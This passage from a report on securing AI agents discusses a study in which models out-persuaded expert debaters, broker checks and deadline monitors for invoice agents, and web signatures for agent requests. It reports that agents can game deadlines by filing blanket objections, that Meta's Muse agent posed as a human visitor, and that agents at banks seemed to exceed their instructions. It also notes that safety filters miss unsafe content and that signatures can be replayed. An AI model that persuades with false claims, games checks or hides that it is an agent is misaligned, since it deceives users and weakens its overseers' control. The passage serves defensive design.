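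Mao and colleagues call agents that only make recommendations "advisory" and exclude them from their definition of an autonomous financial agent, because people take all the actions. That is reasonable in a survey of payment security, but the person who follows the advice often has more authority than the agent. Here the manager, unlike the agent, may change the approved list.

### How far conversation alone can move people

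*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. The study, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, first appeared in June 2026. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations without knowing whether a human or a model was trying to persuade them.

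In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

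In the fourth experiment, each participant had a real bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for this charity for seven years, and some to a model about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them is 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Claude had no payment tool, and the participants gave the money themselves.

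A pound is a small stake, and a finance manager who can take a day to check a supplier may be harder to persuade than a paid survey participant. About 4.5 months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable influence on a new donation decision, but a fraud victim only has to stay convinced until the money is sent.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants hardly noticed the false claims, whose share had a correlation of only 0.05 with the impression that the partner had lied. Labelling text as machine-written may not help either, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that such labels did not make it less persuasive.

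### The reply as a checked output

The company's best remedy is to send the agent's replies through the broker, as it does with payments. The broker could then apply three checks before the manager sees the text.

1. It inserts amounts and account numbers from its own records, so the model cannot misquote them.
2. It displays "trade register checked" or "delivery confirmed" only if the responsible service has signed a statement to that effect.
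3. It passes the remaining free text to a separate program that looks for false or dangerous content.

Fixed rules can carry out the first two checks reliably. Those checks would have prevented the manager from seeing a false "trade register checked", but the agent could still have written that the supplier "looks fine". Only the third check covers that sentence, and it again depends on a model's judgment. The safety filter that Jin, Duan and colleagues tested missed nearly half of the unsafe examples.

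Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy with an automated process that extracts the factual claims from each message and looks them up on the web. A company could run a similar check on each reply before delivering it. The check would delay replies, and it would pass a reply that states only true facts but omits the one that matters.

A limit on length and speed is easier to enforce. In one experiment, the researchers slowed the models to about 92 seconds per message and cut the average message from 294 words to 55. The models were then no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against them. Those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points, so the limit removes the models' advantage over people but does not prevent ordinary persuasion. Participants also felt they learned less, which is a loss if the adviser is honest. The models followed length instructions only loosely, which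 is a reason for the broker to enforce the limit.

Checking replies also reduces employees' privacy, because the checking program reads everything that an employee asks the agent, including questions about illness or a dispute with a superior. Although the company can revoke a permit, it cannot withdraw instructions for making a poison after somebody has read them, so a filter has to check replies before they are delivered. A strict filter will also block some legitimate requests, such as a chemistry teacher's.

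### When the agent does nothing

Suppose the invoice agent overlooks the electricity bill and the supplier cuts off the power. The broker received no request, so it had nothing to refuse. A deadline turns the liveness property that every approved invoice gets paid into a rule whose violation a monitor can detect:

```
without a deadline:  invoice 2207 gets paid at some time
with a deadline:     invoice 2207 gets paid by 31 October
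```

Stopping the agent would not pay the bill, so some other program has to act in time, as the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues does when it starts a refund without the agent. For invoices, the procedure might be:

1. The mail server reports each incoming invoice to the broker. If only the agent reported them, an overlooked invoice would never get a deadline.
2. By 24 October, the broker expects a payment, an objection or a referral to the finance manager.
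3. If it has received none of these, it alerts the manager.
4. If the manager has not responded by 28 October, it alerts a deputy.

The broker could also pay overdue invoices automatically, but then a fraudster would only have to send a false invoice and keep the agent busy until the deadline. The right fallback depends on how much harm it does when it runs unnecessarily.

| Duty | What starts the clock | Fallback | Cost of a needless fallback |
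|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | The mail server's report | Alert the finance manager | A few minutes of the manager's time |
| Warn that a server's disk is nearly full | A measuring program on the server | Send the warning without the agent | One superfluous message |
| Mention that a supplier's email hints at bankruptcy | Nothing, since only the agent has read the email | None | Does not apply |

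Deadlines work for the first two duties because an ordinary program can recognise when those duties arise. They don't work for the third because no fixed rule can pick out the important sentence, which is why the company uses an agent. A second model could read the same mail, but it might miss the same sentence.

An agent can also meet a deadline without doing the work. If any objection suspends the deadline, the agent can write "amount unclear" on every difficult invoice, so somebody has to read a sample of the objections. Managers have to read alerts as well as requests for approval, and a manager who receives forty alerts a day may soon ignore them.

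Brokers also cause omissions. During a long outage of the revocation service, for example, He and Yu's broker refuses every request, so the electricity bill goes unpaid. The program that watches the deadlines should therefore run on another machine and have its own way to reach the manager.

### Agents whose owners use no broker

All these measures depend on an owner who wants them. Anybody can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it on a private computer with any framework. No model provider can refuse a request or notice misuse. A broker restricts an agent run this way only if the owner installs one or the agent needs something from a service that requires a broker.

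The receiving service is thus where others can set conditions. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, proposes three checks for each important request. The service first verifies the signature of the agent's operator and refuses requests without one. It then checks that the person's permission covers this exact action, and finally applies its own limits.

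*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies how the signature could work on the web. It is an IETF working group draft, so it has more standing than the individual drafts by Hartman and Niyikiza, but it is not yet a standard. The operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs its request and includes that address, and the service fetches the keys and verifies the signature. The service can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

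A valid signature proves that the request comes from someone who holds a key published at that address. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another.

The minimum signature also covers too little for a payment, because it has to include the website's name but not the content of the request. Anyone who observes a signed order for 480 euros could therefore attach the same signature to an order for 4,800 euros until the signature expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours. To prevent this, a bank would also have to require a nonce and a signature that covers a hash of the content.

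The greatest weakness is that agents can pretend to be people. According to Meunier and Major, a service can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, because most web requests are unsigned. A website that serves people through ordinary browsers must accept unsigned requests, and an agent that controls such a browser can send them too. A service can require signatures only on an interface reserved for software.

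### What services did in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that books, shops and fills in forms. *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a small test with a website that lists refuse collection dates. Muse used the pages meant for people, although the site also had an interface for programs and a Model Context Protocol server, and it did not identify itself as an agent. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta later began to sign Muse's requests, around 12 October, but that few requests carried a signature.

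Some services already verify such signatures. Cloudflare, whose servers stand in front of many websites, added them to its verified bots programme in July 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026), a company that sells web scraping. Fingerprint, which identifies visitors for websites, requires operators who register an agent to host a signed directory of their keys at a fixed address, as its *Web Bot Auth* explains.

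Better-known companies mostly chose other measures. Amazon's rules of 4 March 2026 require agents to identify themselves and forbid them from posing as ordinary users, and Amazon blocked Muse on 21 September, as Centrum.cz's *Amazon, banky i aerolinky zavírají dveře AI agentům* reports. Yelp, a review site for local businesses, admits only agents that pay for a data licence, according to *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*.

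Four large American financial companies took action on customer-directed AI agents within a week in October. The table is based on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

| Company | Outside agents that log in as the customer | What agents may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Read data through providers such as Plaid |
| Citigroup | Blocked | Read limited data through certain providers |
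| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Read data through a connection still in development |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk under terms effective 24 November | Whatever the customer's login allows, unless the bank withdraws access |

An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate audit trail. Read-only access through an approved provider separates the agent from the customer, as a broker requires, but it excludes payments. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Schwab plans to connect agents through the Model Context Protocol and restrict them to read-only access through its own permissions. An invoice agent could then check a balance at Schwab but not pay anyone.

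Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction by an agent as authorised by the customer. Chase will do the same from January 2027 for customers who give an agent access. The banks therefore seem to think the customer should bear any loss, but their terms don't stop a hidden instruction from causing one. The scale of the problem is uncertain. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which relays reports by Reuters and Axios, mentions agents that seemed to exceed their instructions but no confirmed losses.

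### Who bears the cost of verification

A large provider can sign for millions of users with a few keys, but someone who runs a private agent needs a domain, a secure web server and a routine for replacing keys. If every service also requires registration or a licence fee, small operators will drop out first. Shops face a similar problem. AP2's developers argue that many separate payment schemes would keep small and medium-sized merchants out. A common standard would reduce the burden on both groups.

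Small users also lose more privacy. Meunier and Major exclude anonymous authentication from their protocol and advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, so as not to expose individuals. A customer of a large provider then shares a key with millions of others, but the owner of a private agent may be the only person using a key that every website can recognise.

Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports the objection that the operator of a central register of approved agents would see every booking an agent makes. The company Indicio sells an alternative that ties each agent to a credential issued by a government or bank to the agent's owner. This would help an airline establish whose agent redeemed a customer's miles, but if services required such credentials for ordinary browsing, people could not use agents there without proving their identity.

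The companies that decide which agents to admit also have commercial interests, so a security requirement can also serve to keep a competitor out. Centrum.cz points out that Amazon and the banks are developing their own agents. National Law Review cites an estimate that agents could cost banks 47 billion dollars a year by moving customers' savings to accounts with higher interest.

A service can limit these drawbacks by requiring signatures only for actions where an agent could do serious damage, such as payments to new recipients, and leaving public pages open. For requests without a signature, Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These safeguards work whether a person or an agent makes the request, but they also slow down people who have never used an agent.

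Strict checks on a website can push agents to other channels. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* reports that some British restaurants have returned to telephone bookings because agents took all the free tables online. One restaurateur then received a call from an agent with an almost human voice, which said it was an AI when he asked. Banks have also noticed agents calling their customer service centres.

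Cloud providers could require customers who run agents on the providers' machines to sign all outgoing requests. This rule would cover many agents whose owners use no broker. However, the provider would have to distinguish agents from other programs that visit websites, and owners could move to a less strict provider or their own hardware. If someone runs an open-weight model at home and asks it for dangerous instructions, no bank, platform or cloud provider can intervene, because the question and the answer never leave the machine.
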